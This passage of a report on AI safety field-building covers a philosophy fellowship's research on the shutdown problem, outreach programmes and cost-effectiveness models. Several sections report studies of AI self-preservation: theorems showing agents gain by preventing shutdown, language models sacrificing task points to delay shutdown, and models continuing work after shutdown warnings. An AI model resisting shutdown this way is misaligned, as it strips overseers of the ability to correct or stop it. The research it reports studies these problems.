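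The issue also includes papers on AI risk by several philosophers from outside the fellowship, including David Thorstad. Some of them may have written their papers for the issue, and others may already have had a paper ready to publish.

### Thornley's theorems on the shutdown problem

The shutdown problem is that a capable AI system might have reasons to stop people from switching it off if it misbehaves. In Thornley's version, the task is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Nate Soares and colleagues had posed a broader version in 2015.

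The first theorem concerns an agent with three options. It can leave the button alone, in which case someone presses it with probability g. It can interfere to lower that probability to f, or press the button itself and raise the probability to h. Write U for the value to the agent of what follows if nobody presses the button, and P for the value if somebody does. Then:

Leave = gP + (1 − g)U

Prevent = fP + (1 − f)U

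Prevent − Leave = (g − f)(U − P)

Since g is larger than f, the agent does better by preventing the button press whenever U is larger than P. For example, if U is 10, P is 4, g is 50% and f is 10%, leaving the button alone is worth 7 and preventing the press is worth 9.4. If P were larger than U, the agent would press the button itself. It leaves the button alone only when U and P are exactly equal.

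Thornley's proof does not need numerical values. It needs six assumptions about the agent's preferences:

- They do not depend on which other options are available.
- They are transitive, so an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- A higher chance of something better is better.
- Moving probability between equally good prospects makes no difference.
- The agent plans by predicting its own later choices and working backwards.
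- The agent has no feelings about tampering with the button as such, only about the results.

The other two theorems make the difficulty more general. Agents that satisfy similar conditions will often care whether the button is pressed, and the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to get the outcome it prefers. A patient agent gives more weight to the distant future, so it has more to lose from being switched off today.

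A design that relies on U and P being exactly equal is fragile, because if an agent is indifferent between stopping now and running for another hour, one extra dollar of profit in that hour breaks the tie. Thornley instead gives up completeness, the assumption that an agent either prefers one of two options or is exactly indifferent between them. An agent with incomplete preferences can have no preference between two options and still have none after one of them improves slightly. People often seem to be like this about very different careers, such as medicine and music, where a small raise in one doesn't settle which to choose.

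This helps engineers because any solution has to break at least one of the assumptions, so they can check which ones each proposal breaks. It is also a fair example of the guidance for technical work that CAIS hoped for.

### Training agents not to care when they stop

Thornley then applied the idea to machine learning himself. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) set out to train agents that have preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths, a condition they call POST ("Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories"). They define preference by behaviour alone. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random.

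The agents moved around a small grid and collected coins. A button on the grid delayed shutdown by a few steps. The researchers put each agent through the same grid many times and multiplied its reward by

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k)

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, N is how often the agent has already picked a run of that length, i is the number of the current run, and k is how many lengths are available. Take λ = 0.9, two lengths, and the fifth run. If the agent has picked the short length all four times, a fifth short run earns 0.81 of the usual reward and a long run earns about 1.23 times the usual reward. The agent cannot remember its earlier runs, so it can't simply alternate. Its best policy is to pick a length at random and then collect as many coins as it can in that time. The researchers proved this and found that simple agents learned it.

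*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026), which Thornley co-authored, extended the method to neural networks and language models. The first version, from April 2026, reported that a language model scored 0.96 for randomness between lengths, where 1 is a fair coin toss. The team later found that the order of the answer options had partly affected the language-model results. They reran the experiments on four larger models with the order shuffled, and the October 2026 version reports scores between 0.65 and 0.88, against at most 0.06 for conventionally trained models.

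The harder test was whether the models would then refuse to give up points for a better chance of a later shutdown. In one example, a model is summarising a legal case and will probably be shut down early. Its summary will be worth 3 points if shutdown is early and 9 if it is late. The model can spend time on a script that makes late shutdown more likely, but this lowers the summary's score by two points in either case. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, so a model that maximises its expected score will write it, while a model with no preference about when it is shut down will not. The table shows how often the models gave up points in this way.

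| Model | Conventional training | POST training | Conventional, small gain on offer | POST, small gain on offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

The training moved all four models in the intended direction. It probably did more than add noise, since random answering would pull the rates towards 50% and two models fell slightly below that on the small-gain test. But on the main test, every model still gave something up to delay shutdown at least about two-thirds of the time. These are fairly small models answering multiple-choice questions, so the result is weak evidence of how a capable agent with real control over its own servers would behave.

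### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad accepts the theorem for the sake of argument but doubts that it supports fears of catastrophe. His dog would prefer to eat something disgusting, but when he tells the dog to drop it, the dog's preference changes and it obeys. Thorstad argues that the theorem covers only the preferences an agent has before it hears a command. He rejects the sixth assumption because an urgent request to shut down is evidence that something terrible may happen otherwise, and an agent that cares about what people want will not be indifferent between obeying and tampering with the button.

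The argument works only if the agent does care. Thornley's proposal is meant as a failsafe for agents that have learned the wrong goals, and Thornley and colleagues object that a similar solution seems to require solving alignment first. Thorstad answers that an agent could fall well short of perfect alignment and still heed an emphatic warning about catastrophe. They disagree mainly about how badly training is likely to go wrong, which theorems about preferences can't settle.

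Experiments on current models have not settled it either. Thorstad discusses a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which three leading models kept working after a shutdown warning in 88% to 95% of trials. When DeepMind researchers made the instructions clearer, the resistance they were studying disappeared, which suggests the models had been unsure which instruction to follow.

Thorstad's other objection is that POST makes agents perform worse. In a grid with one coin close by and a fortune that an agent can reach only by delaying shutdown, a conventional agent takes the fortune every time, while a POST agent takes it half the time, however large it is. Thornley and colleagues reply that this random choice belongs to training, where agents choose between certain outcomes. In the real world every choice involves some uncertainty, and there a POST agent should refuse to give anything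 up for more time. That makes the loss smaller but doesn't remove it. In the legal example, the agent settles for an expected 5.1 points when it could have had 5.5.

Thorstad counts Thornley's theorem among the most prominent formal arguments that shutdown will be difficult. Two sets of tests for language models, *Instrumental Choices* (2026) and *ShutdownMod* (2026), also cite Thornley's work. The citations show that the researchers knew about the theorems, but they might have run the same tests without them. The only experiments that clearly depend on the theorems are in papers Thornley helped to write.

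### Gallow on whether different goals lead to the same means

According to a much older argument, an AI system with almost any goal has reason to stay switched on and gather resources, because both would help it achieve that goal. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence, and it supports many predictions that advanced AI will be dangerous by default. Gallow asked how much of it follows from decision theory alone. He imagined a perfectly rational agent with randomly selected desires and looked for choices it would be more likely than chance to make.

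He found three such biases. The small examples below are illustrations, not his own.

The agent tends to keep its options open. If one door leads to a single outcome, another leads to a choice between two, and the agent's preferences among the three are random, its favourite is behind the second door two times in three. With nine outcomes behind that door, the chance rises to nine in ten.

The agent also tends to protect its current desires. If its values for two outcomes are drawn at random between 0 and 1, it can expect about 0.67 from picking the one it prefers. If its desires will change at random before it picks, it can expect only 0.5 by its current standards.

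It also tends to leave less to chance. A gamble's value averages good and bad outcomes, so a gamble is rarely the best of many options. If the options are two certain outcomes and a coin toss between two others, with the outcomes' values drawn from a bell curve, the coin toss is the best option about 30% of the time, rather than a third.

Gallow found no general bias towards self-preservation, self-improvement or acquiring resources, the other items on Bostrom's list. He concluded that the biases he did find gave at best weak support to the claim that superintelligent machines would probably cause a catastrophe.

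The first bias will often favour survival, because an agent that is switched off has no options left. But the world goes on after a shutdown, and an agent with random desires may well prefer one of the futures in which it is off. The strength of the bias depends on how many distinct futures the agent can reach by staying on, which varies from case to case. A more basic limitation is that training selects an AI system's desires, so they won't be random, and they could turn out to be much safer than random ones or much more dangerous.

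Gallow made it harder to treat instrumental convergence as a single claim that is either true or false. Thorstad cites him among the critics of the argument and asks for extra premises about what an agent's goals contain. The research agenda from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, lists the drafts by Gallow and Thornley as examples of the decision-theoretic work the institute wanted more of.

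Gallow's conclusion and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument that agents built on language models make catastrophe less likely were also awkward for CAIS, which was founded out of concern about catastrophic risk. Fellows were evidently free to disagree with the people paying them.

### Two former fellows on what AI safety is

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, applied the fellowship's method to the name of the field. They define AI safety research as research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They say that many researchers would accept this definition if asked but do not follow it in practice. Instead, they argue, the field concentrates on catastrophes from future systems and treats work on biased algorithms, privacy or misinformation as marginal or as not AI safety at all. Researchers have also begun to describe the field as a branch of safety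 engineering, which they think is a mistake too.

The boundary of a field affects who collaborates, whose work gets funded and which experts governments consult. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want the two groups of researchers to work together more closely, and people who study social harms to have a place in political discussions of AI safety. They were already thinking along these lines during the fellowship. In July 2023 they wrote an op-ed for the *Boston Globe* about both the present and future harms of AI.

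A funder might object that a definition this broad doesn't help them decide what to pay for. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would have funders compare projects by how much harm each is likely to prevent. That is reasonable in principle, but comparing a rare catastrophe with a common injustice is very difficult, and a narrow definition lets a funder avoid doing so.

The definition of AI safety also affects how one measures field-building. If a fellowship prompts a philosopher to give up work on algorithmic fairness and study the shutdown problem, it has added a researcher to AI safety on the narrow definition. On the broad definition, she was already in the field, and the fellowship changed only her research direction.

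### Where the fellows went

Thornley changed subject most clearly. His Oxford doctorate was on a question in moral philosophy, according to the Future Impact Group (FIG), which runs part-time research projects. In 2026 he was at MIT and still working on shutdown. But the fellowship may not deserve all the credit. CAIS listed his first AI draft, "There are No Coherence Theorems", in February 2023, barely a month after the programme started, so he had probably been thinking about the subject already. He also had a post at the Global Priorities Institute, which wanted this kind of work.

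Several other fellows have continued to work on AI. D'Alessandro, who was at the Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy in 2023, and Kirk-Giannini, of Rutgers University–Newark, published a survey of approaches to AI safety in 2025. Harding has written with Sharadin on how to measure what AI systems can do. These papers are better evidence of a lasting change than Gallow's or Goldstein's 2025 articles, because those began as drafts during the fellowship and took two years to be published. The collaborations also suggest that the fellowship created working relationships, since each is between two former fellows.

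Some of the group took an early interest in the welfare of AI systems. The Center for AI Safety's page *Cameron Kirk-Giannini* lists AI wellbeing first among his topics as a fellow, and he and Goldstein published "A Case for AI Wellbeing" on a philosophy blog in July 2023. Kirk-Giannini has since written on both welfare and safety. Long later led Eleos AI, a non-profit that studies AI welfare, but he had worked on AI consciousness before the fellowship, so he was continuing in the same direction.

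Timing makes all these cases harder to judge. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the call for applications and the first day of the fellowship. Many philosophers took up AI over the next two years without anyone paying them to, and some of the fellows would surely have done so without the fellowship. The fellowship may have had more effect on which part of the subject they chose. A philosopher of language who became curious about ChatGPT in 2023 could easily have written about whether it understands English, but seven months among safety researchers made shutdown or deception a more likely topic.

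The organisers had said they would be excited to run the programme again in 2024 if it went well, but by November 2026 CAIS still listed only the 2023 edition. The closest successor is FIG's "Philosophy for Safe AI", which offered projects of five to ten hours a week in spring 2025, with Thornley among the project leads. FIG and another mentoring programme, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, helped to start the experiments on language models, so those results can't be credited to the fellowship alone.

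Other schemes are smaller or less focused on safety. ValuesLab's Student Research Fellowship pays students $2,500 for a semester of research on AI, values and philosophy, with a mentor and computing power if they need it. The Institute of Philosophy's Visiting Fellowship in London offered a desk for six weeks to people who already work on the philosophy of AI. Neither would let a philosopher from another specialism work full-time on AI safety for seven months.

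## Talks, workshops and prizes aimed at academics

Few professors could leave their own research for seven months, as the CAIS fellows did, so field-builders also run events that take an hour or a weekend. A statistician might go to a talk on AI safety at her university thinking the subject is science fiction. If she already cites the speaker's papers, she may leave thinking it is respectable. If the speaker describes an AI failure as a problem of estimating rare events, she may also see that her methods apply. But to start work she needs collaborators and a first project small enough to give to a student, and an hour's talk rarely provides either.

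Other formats are meant to fill that gap. Invitation-only workshops keep researchers together for a day or two, long enough to find collaborators. Conference socials are a cheaper way to make introductions. Prizes give entrants a first project with a deadline, though the organiser may never meet them. Many fellowships also have a speaker series, but its audience has already joined the field, so the talks can only affect what they do within it.

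### Prizes and conference events

CAIS has tried a prize, a workshop and a social at NeurIPS. The prize was the 2022 Trojan Detection Competition. A Trojan is a behaviour that someone has hidden in a neural network, such as misreading any stop sign with a certain sticker on it. Detecting Trojans matters for safety because a dangerous AI system might also behave well until a particular situation arises. CAIS later gave approximate costs for all three events.

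| Event | Budget | Prize money within it | Cost per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan Detection Competition | $65,000 | $50,000 | about $300 |
| ML Safety Workshop | $110,000 | $100,000 | about $200 |
| ML Safety Social | $5,200 | none | about $15 |

These figures imply roughly 220 entrants to the competition, 550 participants in the workshop and 350 guests at the social. The last two counts are generous, because they are CAIS's rough estimates of how many people heard at least one complete talk at the workshop or stayed at the social for more than five minutes. In CAIS's models, the social is the best value of the three, though a social is hard to scale up.

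Prizes can be a cheap way to get people to work on a problem, because the organiser pays only the winners. The Trojan competition's $50,000 in awards comes to about $230 per entrant. At the workshop, CAIS gave awards to authors who added an appendix about their paper's bearing on existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover. Writing the appendix makes the author think about that risk but doesn't change the research in the paper.

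SafeBench, the later competition for safety benchmarks, offered five prizes of $20,000 and three of $50,000, with money from Schmidt Sciences. The Center for AI Safety reported that 120 researchers had registered by the end of 2024. Registering takes much less effort than building a benchmark, so there were probably fewer serious entrants.

CAIS also ran a NeurIPS workshop on AI agents in December 2024, which accepted 34 of 51 submitted papers, and socials at two other conferences for an estimated 200 or more researchers. Its smallest event that year, an August meeting of 20 people on how to secure and govern AI chips, may have had the best chance of bringing in outsiders. Fourteen of the attendees were professors who specialised in hardware security, and they could contribute without changing specialism. In May 2026, CAIS and FAR.AI held a workshop for a similar audience on verifying how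 companies develop AI, alongside a major computer security conference.

### FAR.AI's Alignment Workshops

FAR.AI's Alignment Workshops are the main invitation-only series. FAR.AI's *Past Events* page lists eight between February 2023 and July 2026. Most took place alongside a big machine-learning conference, when many of the people FAR.AI wanted to attend were already in town. Attendance figures are available for five.

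| Workshop | Date | Participants | Held beside |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | February 2023 | 80 | – |
| New Orleans | December 2023 | 149 | NeurIPS |
| Vienna | July 2024 | 129 | ICML |
| London | March 2026 | over 200 | – |
| Seoul | July 2026 | nearly 200 | ICML |

The New Orleans programme covered oversight, interpretability, robustness, generalisation and governance (Tan, 2024, *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023*). Good Ventures lists a grant of $166,500 for the event. If that covered the whole cost, FAR.AI spent about $1,100 per participant, about 75 times the cost per guest of the CAIS social, though the workshop lasted two days and the social only an evening. The Vienna workshop lasted one day and had 11 invited speakers, including Stuart Russell and Jan Leike, and 12 lightning talks (*Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024*, 2024).

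The Seoul programme included good examples of speakers explaining safety in terms that other researchers and engineers already use. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) summarises the opening panel, where Stephan Rabanser of Princeton pointed out that regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants never certify a system on one accuracy score. He proposed measuring AI agents on consistency, robustness, predictability and operational safety, and said that accuracy had risen across recent models while reliability had barely changed. An engineer could work on that problem without first accepting any argument about superintelligence. Alan Chan, of the research group GovAI, gave the audience something closer to a first project by asking them to build measurements of whether safety research is keeping pace with AI capabilities.

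The *FAR.AI Events Expression of Interest Form* says that FAR.AI's programmes are invite-only and that applicants should not expect a reply. *London Alignment Workshop 2026* describes the London event as a meeting of researchers, policymakers and others. One newcomer who attended wrote in *My First AI Safety Workshop* (2026) that the bar to attend was higher than expected, though the writer had already entered the field through a fellowship in Cambridge. Choosing guests helps FAR.AI get the senior people it wants, but it also creates a selection effect, since someone who gives up two days for an alignment workshop is probably already interested.

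The published evidence of results consists of testimonials. Brad Knox of UT Austin called the workshop the most productive academic event he had attended for the time it took. Anca Dragan also endorsed it, but she runs AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, so she did not need to be recruited to the field. The 80 people at the first workshop have had more than three years to change their research direction. FAR.AI has the guest list and could search their publications to find out how many did.

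### Speaker series inside fellowships

MATS runs a seminar series for its fellows. Its co-director has said that the seminars drew more engagement than the workshops and reading groups on AI safety strategy that MATS had tried many times. He was answering a critic who claimed that half the fellows could not explain why AI might threaten human survival. The co-director disputed this. He agreed that fellows now spend more time on experiments and less on strategy documents, but added that the seminars feature some prominent strategists.

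He gave no attendance figures, and a seminar needs less preparation than a reading group, so higher engagement may only mean that seminars are easier to attend. Another commenter suspected that fellows skip optional activities because they are competing for money to extend their research. Each fellow also has a mentor and a project by the time the speakers arrive. For these reasons, a seminar is more likely to influence a fellow's next project than the current one. The philosophy fellowship's guest speakers, by contrast, came while some fellows were still choosing topics. FAR.AI's weekly seminar in Berkeley, which is also streamed, has a wider audience.

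### Gates's interviews with 97 researchers

The best direct evidence on whether a conversation can change a researcher's mind comes from Vael Gates, who interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, 92 were randomly selected from submissions to two leading conferences, and acquaintances recommended the other five. More than a third were doctoral students. Gates writes in *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* that each conversation took 40 to 60 minutes and included arguments for why advanced AI might be dangerous.

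Gates put two arguments to them: that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from switching them off. Each argument persuaded 55 of the 97 at some point in the conversation, though the two groups of 55 were not identical. About three-quarters of the 97 had heard of AI safety, but only 41% of AI alignment.

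Only 55 people gave a usable answer when Gates asked whether they would work on alignment. Three already did, and 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or would need a more specific question or some incentive. Those who weren't interested tended to say that it wasn't their problem, that they wanted to see examples in current systems, or that they weren't the right people for it. These answers support the idea that researchers need a suitable first project as well as persuasion.

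Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had caused them to do something new in their work. People who had rejected the first argument were more likely than the others to report a lasting effect on their beliefs, but less likely to report doing something new.

None of the 13 people who had been potentially interested reported a new action, though 2 of them didn't reply. The 12 people who did report one had either said no to working on alignment or had no recorded answer. Of the 28 people who had said no and replied, 7 took some action. With numbers this small, the difference between the two groups could be chance, but it is a reason not to use interest at the end of a conversation to predict what someone will do.

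The follow-up asked only yes-or-no questions, so a lasting effect could mean that someone had become less worried, and a new action could be as small as reading a paper. The study had no comparison group. Gates tended not to ask sceptical interviewees about working on alignment, to avoid annoying them, and one person coded most of the answers, with no systematic check. Even so, answers from an almost random sample are much better evidence than feedback from people who chose to attend a workshop.

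The interviews also took place before ChatGPT, and far more researchers have thought about AI risk since then. But their familiarity with it may still be shallow. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, finds that many have had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety.

### Which introductions researchers liked

Gates and Collin Burns also tested written and recorded introductions to AI safety. *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?* describes a 2022 pilot in which randomly chosen authors from three machine-learning conferences rated each item from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. Gates and Burns clarified in a reply to a reader that most items had 28 raters and a few had 29 or 30.

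A series of blog posts by the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt came first. A talk by Gates about the interviews and an essay by Sam Bowman tied for second, followed by pieces from John Schulman and Stuart Russell. The raters tended to dislike two pieces that are popular in effective altruism, an essay by Ajeya Cotra and, even more, a long philosophical report by Joe Carlsmith. In their comments, they asked for empirical evidence and for authors who did AI research, and complained about philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear.

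Several readers objected that the test measured whether people liked a text, not whether it changed their minds. Steinhardt's series is mostly about how AI systems change in kind as they grow, and one reader noted that it barely mentions alignment. By these measures, an excellent article on another subject could have won. Researchers who disliked Carlsmith's report may have disliked its conclusion, and if so, better writing wouldn't help. Another reader suggested swapping the authors' names to see how much of the ranking came from their status. Gates agreed that status probably mattered but doubted there would be time or money to test it.

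Gates's own talk was among the items tested, and the participants probably knew who was running the test. Gates thought this made little difference because they were happy to criticise. The pilot can help anyone choosing a reading for a sceptical colleague, but it can't show whether a text that researchers enjoy does more for the field than a memorable one that annoys them.

### Arkose's individual calls

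Gates later founded Arkose, a non-profit that offered experienced machine-learning researchers and engineers one-to-one calls. It emailed 200 to 500 of them a week, and 2.3% responded. Between December 2023 and June 2025 it spoke to 311 people, for 37 minutes on average, and only 4% had more than one call. Staff explained the risks, suggested research related to the person's expertise, and pointed out jobs and grants. They could also introduce people to one of 41 expert advisers. During the calls, 114 people set goals for Arkose to check on later.

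Arkose reported that 78% of people who gave feedback on their first call said it had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. But only 52% of callers gave feedback. If the call accelerated nobody else's involvement, the figure for all callers would be about 41%. Respondents filled in the form immediately after the call, so they were predicting what they would do.

An earlier update from Arkose, based on 86 responses after 161 calls, shows how large they expected the effect to be.

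| Expected effect of the call | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Up to 3 months' acceleration | 61.6% |
| 3 to 12 months' acceleration | 13.9% |
| Significant change of trajectory | 3.5% |

So most of the benefit people reported was a head start of three months or less on something they already expected to do. The 3.5% comes to three people, though that could still be good value. When it was running out of money, Arkose asked for $200,000 to run another 300 to 800 calls over a year, or $250 to $667 per call. At three changes of trajectory in 161 calls, each change would cost between about $13,000 and $36,000, compared with $60,000 for one CAIS philosopher's stipend. But this estimate depends on three people having correctly predicted their own futures within minutes of a conversation.

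Arkose also sent callers a form after six months and reported that they had taken various concrete steps. It kept much of its analysis private to protect the callers, so outsiders could not check how many had changed what they studied.

Arkose closed in 2025 for lack of money, after several funders told it that it fell just short of their bar. Its staff got little explanation, but guessed that funders might have worried that clumsy outreach would put senior researchers off the subject, the same worry that Open Philanthropy had about rejecting applicants in 2015. The closure shows that favourable feedback from participants was not enough to persuade funders, but it is not evidence that the calls failed. By the time Arkose closed, Gates had moved to FAR.AI as head of community.

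### Open problems for mathematicians

The researchers in Gates's interviews wanted specific technical questions that suited their skills. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) offers such questions to mathematicians, and Levine says he wants to recruit them. He arranges the paper by branch of mathematics so that readers can find their own, and ends each section with an open problem that requires no experience of AI safety.

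The logic section starts from the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Levine's players are computer programs that can read each other's code. One program, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Two FairBots seem stuck, since each needs a proof about the other before it can cooperate.

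Löb's theorem, from mathematical logic, shows that the two FairBots cooperate. By the theorem, a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Let P be "both FairBots cooperate". If a proof of P exists, each program will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. The system can prove this, so it can also prove P, and both programs cooperate.

A real program cannot search through proofs forever. Two FairBots that check only proofs of up to k symbols still cooperate if k is large enough, but how large is an open problem. Levine suggests that a graduate student could start by picking two simple programs, running the search in a weak logical system, and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate. The answer matters for safety because AI agents that can inspect each other might cooperate in useful ways or collude against the people they work for.

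Levine published the paper in September 2026, so it is too early to look for results. He invites readers to submit solutions and new problems to a public repository, so it should eventually be possible to see who took part and what they had worked on before.

### Relabelled research

Critics worry that much of the work prizes and workshops attract is existing research with a new label. For example, a logician who already studies the lengths of proofs could solve Levine's problem and go back to her old questions, or even submit a theorem she was about to publish anyway. Offering money makes this more likely, because someone with a nearly finished paper has the best chance of meeting a deadline.

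CAIS's assumptions partly support the critics. Its staff did not expect the NeurIPS workshop to significantly increase the amount of relevant research that authors did. For the Trojan competition, they assumed that academic entrants were 50% likely to be working on relevant Trojan research already. Labels also caused confusion in Gates's interviews. When asked about working on the safety of advanced AI, some researchers said yes because they already worked on the safety of current systems.

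Organisers mainly reply that small changes after the event can justify it even if the submissions are not new. CAIS assumed the Trojan competition would shift 2% of academic entrants' later research towards the topic, and it thought the appendices on existential risk could plausibly have a similar small effect. It also argued for choosing prize topics more carefully. One suggestion was a prize for making AI systems averse to gaining power, which would be harder to win with a standard paper on robustness.

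Workshops can also be useful for bringing existing work together. In April 2024, FAR.AI held a workshop for scientists who had independently arrived at similar ideas about mathematical guarantees for AI safety. They produced a joint position paper on what they called "Guaranteed Safe AI". The paper could influence other researchers even if no participant changed direction, because a named agenda is easier to join than scattered papers.

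How much relabelling matters depends partly on whether researchers need to care about existential risk to do useful work on it, which Gates called a crux in the discussion of the 2022 pilot. If a good theorem about cooperation is equally useful whatever its author believes, an organiser can pay for it regardless of the author's motive. But if the hard part is noticing which problems matter as AI changes, a researcher who came for the prize money may choose the wrong ones next time. In the same discussion, one reader argued for starting with uncontroversial topics and letting researchers reach the larger worries themselves, an approach another reader found uncomfortably close to propaganda.

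CAIS got its figures by asking people who ran such programmes what they believed about the participants. It acknowledged that this method was not robust and recommended comparing participants' research before and after an event with that of a control group.

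## Models that estimate a programme's value

The usual argument for field-building compares a year a safety researcher spends on her own work with a year she spends persuading an equally able friend to take up the subject. If the friend agrees and stays, the field gains a whole career for one year of her work. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, a post by a member of Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, calls this the multiplier effect argument. In July 2023, CAIS published models that estimate the same kind of gain for seven programmes, including its competition, workshop and social at NeurIPS.

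### When recruiting beats research

The case for recruiting others instead of doing research depends on how good the forgone research would have been and how easily people can be persuaded to change careers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a researcher gives up a year of her own work to recruit a friend who would then work on safety for 30 years. If the two are equally able, recruiting beats research as long as its chance of success is better than 1 in 30. But the friend may have been about to join the field anyway. If he would have joined two years later, success adds only two years of research, so the chance must be better than 1 in 2. If her research is also ten times as valuable as his, those two years add less than she gives up, even if she is certain to succeed.

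The Coefficient Giving post focuses on whether programmes can change careers, and cites a survey in which most respondents named a programme the funder supports among their main influences. Its author offers intuitions about the value of the forgone research and admits to having no rigorous method of comparison.

Recruiting a recruiter is useful only if somebody further down the chain does research. If everyone accepted the argument, the field would consist of recruiters and produce no research. So the argument can't show that recruiting is better in general, only that the field currently has too few recruiters for its number of researchers. The post does make a claim of this kind when it says that many of the next people hired by established technical and policy groups could do more good by founding or helping to lead a field-building organisation.

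*AI safety undervalues founders* also argues that the low status of founders and field-builders slows the field's growth. Its author is a founder and field-builder, and declares the conflict of interest. The post reports that applications to MATS are growing 2.2-fold a year from mentors and 1.8-fold a year from would-be fellows. Since the mentors are researchers, this is mild evidence against the worry about a field of recruiters. But applicants may not go on to careers in the field, and we can't tell from these growth rates how many would have entered it without help.

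### The quality-adjusted research year

*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* and *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) set out the CAIS models. Both measure benefit in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is 2,000 hours of research done today by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, or resistance to hostile inputs. The formula for each participant is

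QARYs = s × a × ∫ h(t) · r(t) · p(t) · d(t) · q(t) dt

where t runs from 0 to 60 years after the programme starts.

| Factor | Meaning | Values CAIS used |
|---|---|---|
| s, scientist-equivalence | Worth of an hour's work compared with a research scientist's | Professor 10, scientist 1, engineer 0.1, PhD student 0.1 |
| a, ability | Research ability compared with the average in machine learning | 0.9 to 1.5 for students, 1 for professionals |
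| h, labour | Share of a full research year worked | 1 for full-time research |
| r, relevance | Worth of the topic compared with adversarial robustness | 0 for topics of little relevance, 10 for Trojans, 100 for aversion to power |
| p, productivity | Output compared with the person's career peak | About 0.5 midway through a PhD |
| d, time discount | Worth of research in year t compared with today | 0.8^t |
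| q, staying | Chance of still working in AI | Falls over the career |

For students, s is an average over their possible careers. CAIS estimated each student's chances of seriously pursuing safety research, getting into a top PhD programme and finding a job at a strong institution. The model counts someone who finishes a PhD as 0.67 scientists on average, which includes a small chance of becoming a professor, who counts as ten scientists.

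CAIS's simplest example is a $100,000 programme for 100 scientists. Each has a 1% chance of switching from an irrelevant topic to adversarial robustness for 60 years, with no discounting. The expected gain is 0.6 QARYs per scientist and 60 in total, or 600 per million dollars.

To allow for people who would have done safety research anyway, CAIS calculates each participant's QARYs with the programme and without it, and counts only the difference. In the Trojan competition, it assumed that half of the academic entrants' research would have been on relevant Trojan problems regardless (relevance 10) and the other half on topics worth 0.1. Their average without the programme is therefore 5.05. Afterwards, 2% of their research moves to Trojans:

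0.98 × 5.05 + 0.02 × 10 ≈ 5.15

The gain is 0.1. If 90% of their research had already been on Trojans, the same 2% shift would have produced a gain of only 0.02, because most of the research that moved would already have been on the topic. So the estimate of what people were researching before matters as much as the estimate of how many changed.

This calculation compares each participant with the same participant in a world without the programme, so it leaves out effects on everyone else. If a student group helps Ruth win a PhD place that would otherwise have gone to another student with the same interests, the model counts her gain but not the other student's loss.

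### The results

CAIS compared the programmes with paying a scientist to work on Trojans for one year and with paying a PhD student to do so for five. It assumed that the scientist and the student each had ten times the average ability and would otherwise have done nothing relevant to safety. But it also assumed that the benefit ended with the funding, whereas programme participants could go on producing quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) for the rest of their careers.

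| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| MLSS, a summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, the 2022 competition | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
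| NeurIPS social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| *Baseline: scientist for one year* | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| *Baseline: PhD student for five years* | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

Atlas, a ten-day programme, came last because it cost so much per student. It had wider aims than safety research, which the model excludes. MLSS was CAIS's own course, already discontinued, and CAIS assumed it had little effect on what its students went on to study. The student group is a composite of several real ones and did better partly because its members included PhD students, who start research sooner.

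The workshop and social score far higher than the other programmes because they cost little per person and attracted professors, each of whom counts as much as 100 PhD students. CAIS presented the models as support for decisions and expected a sensible portfolio to include programmes with lower scores.

CAIS also modelled two changes to its own events. Cutting $75,000 of awards from the workshop would reduce the benefit from 360 QARYs to 250, so the cheaper version would achieve more than twice as much per dollar. Moving the prize from Trojans to aversion to power would raise the benefit from 26 QARYs to 490, even with $15,000 less in awards. CAIS rated the new topic ten times as relevant as Trojans, but the gain is more than tenfold because half of the research a Trojan prize attracts was already on Trojans.

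### The Trojan competition, step by step

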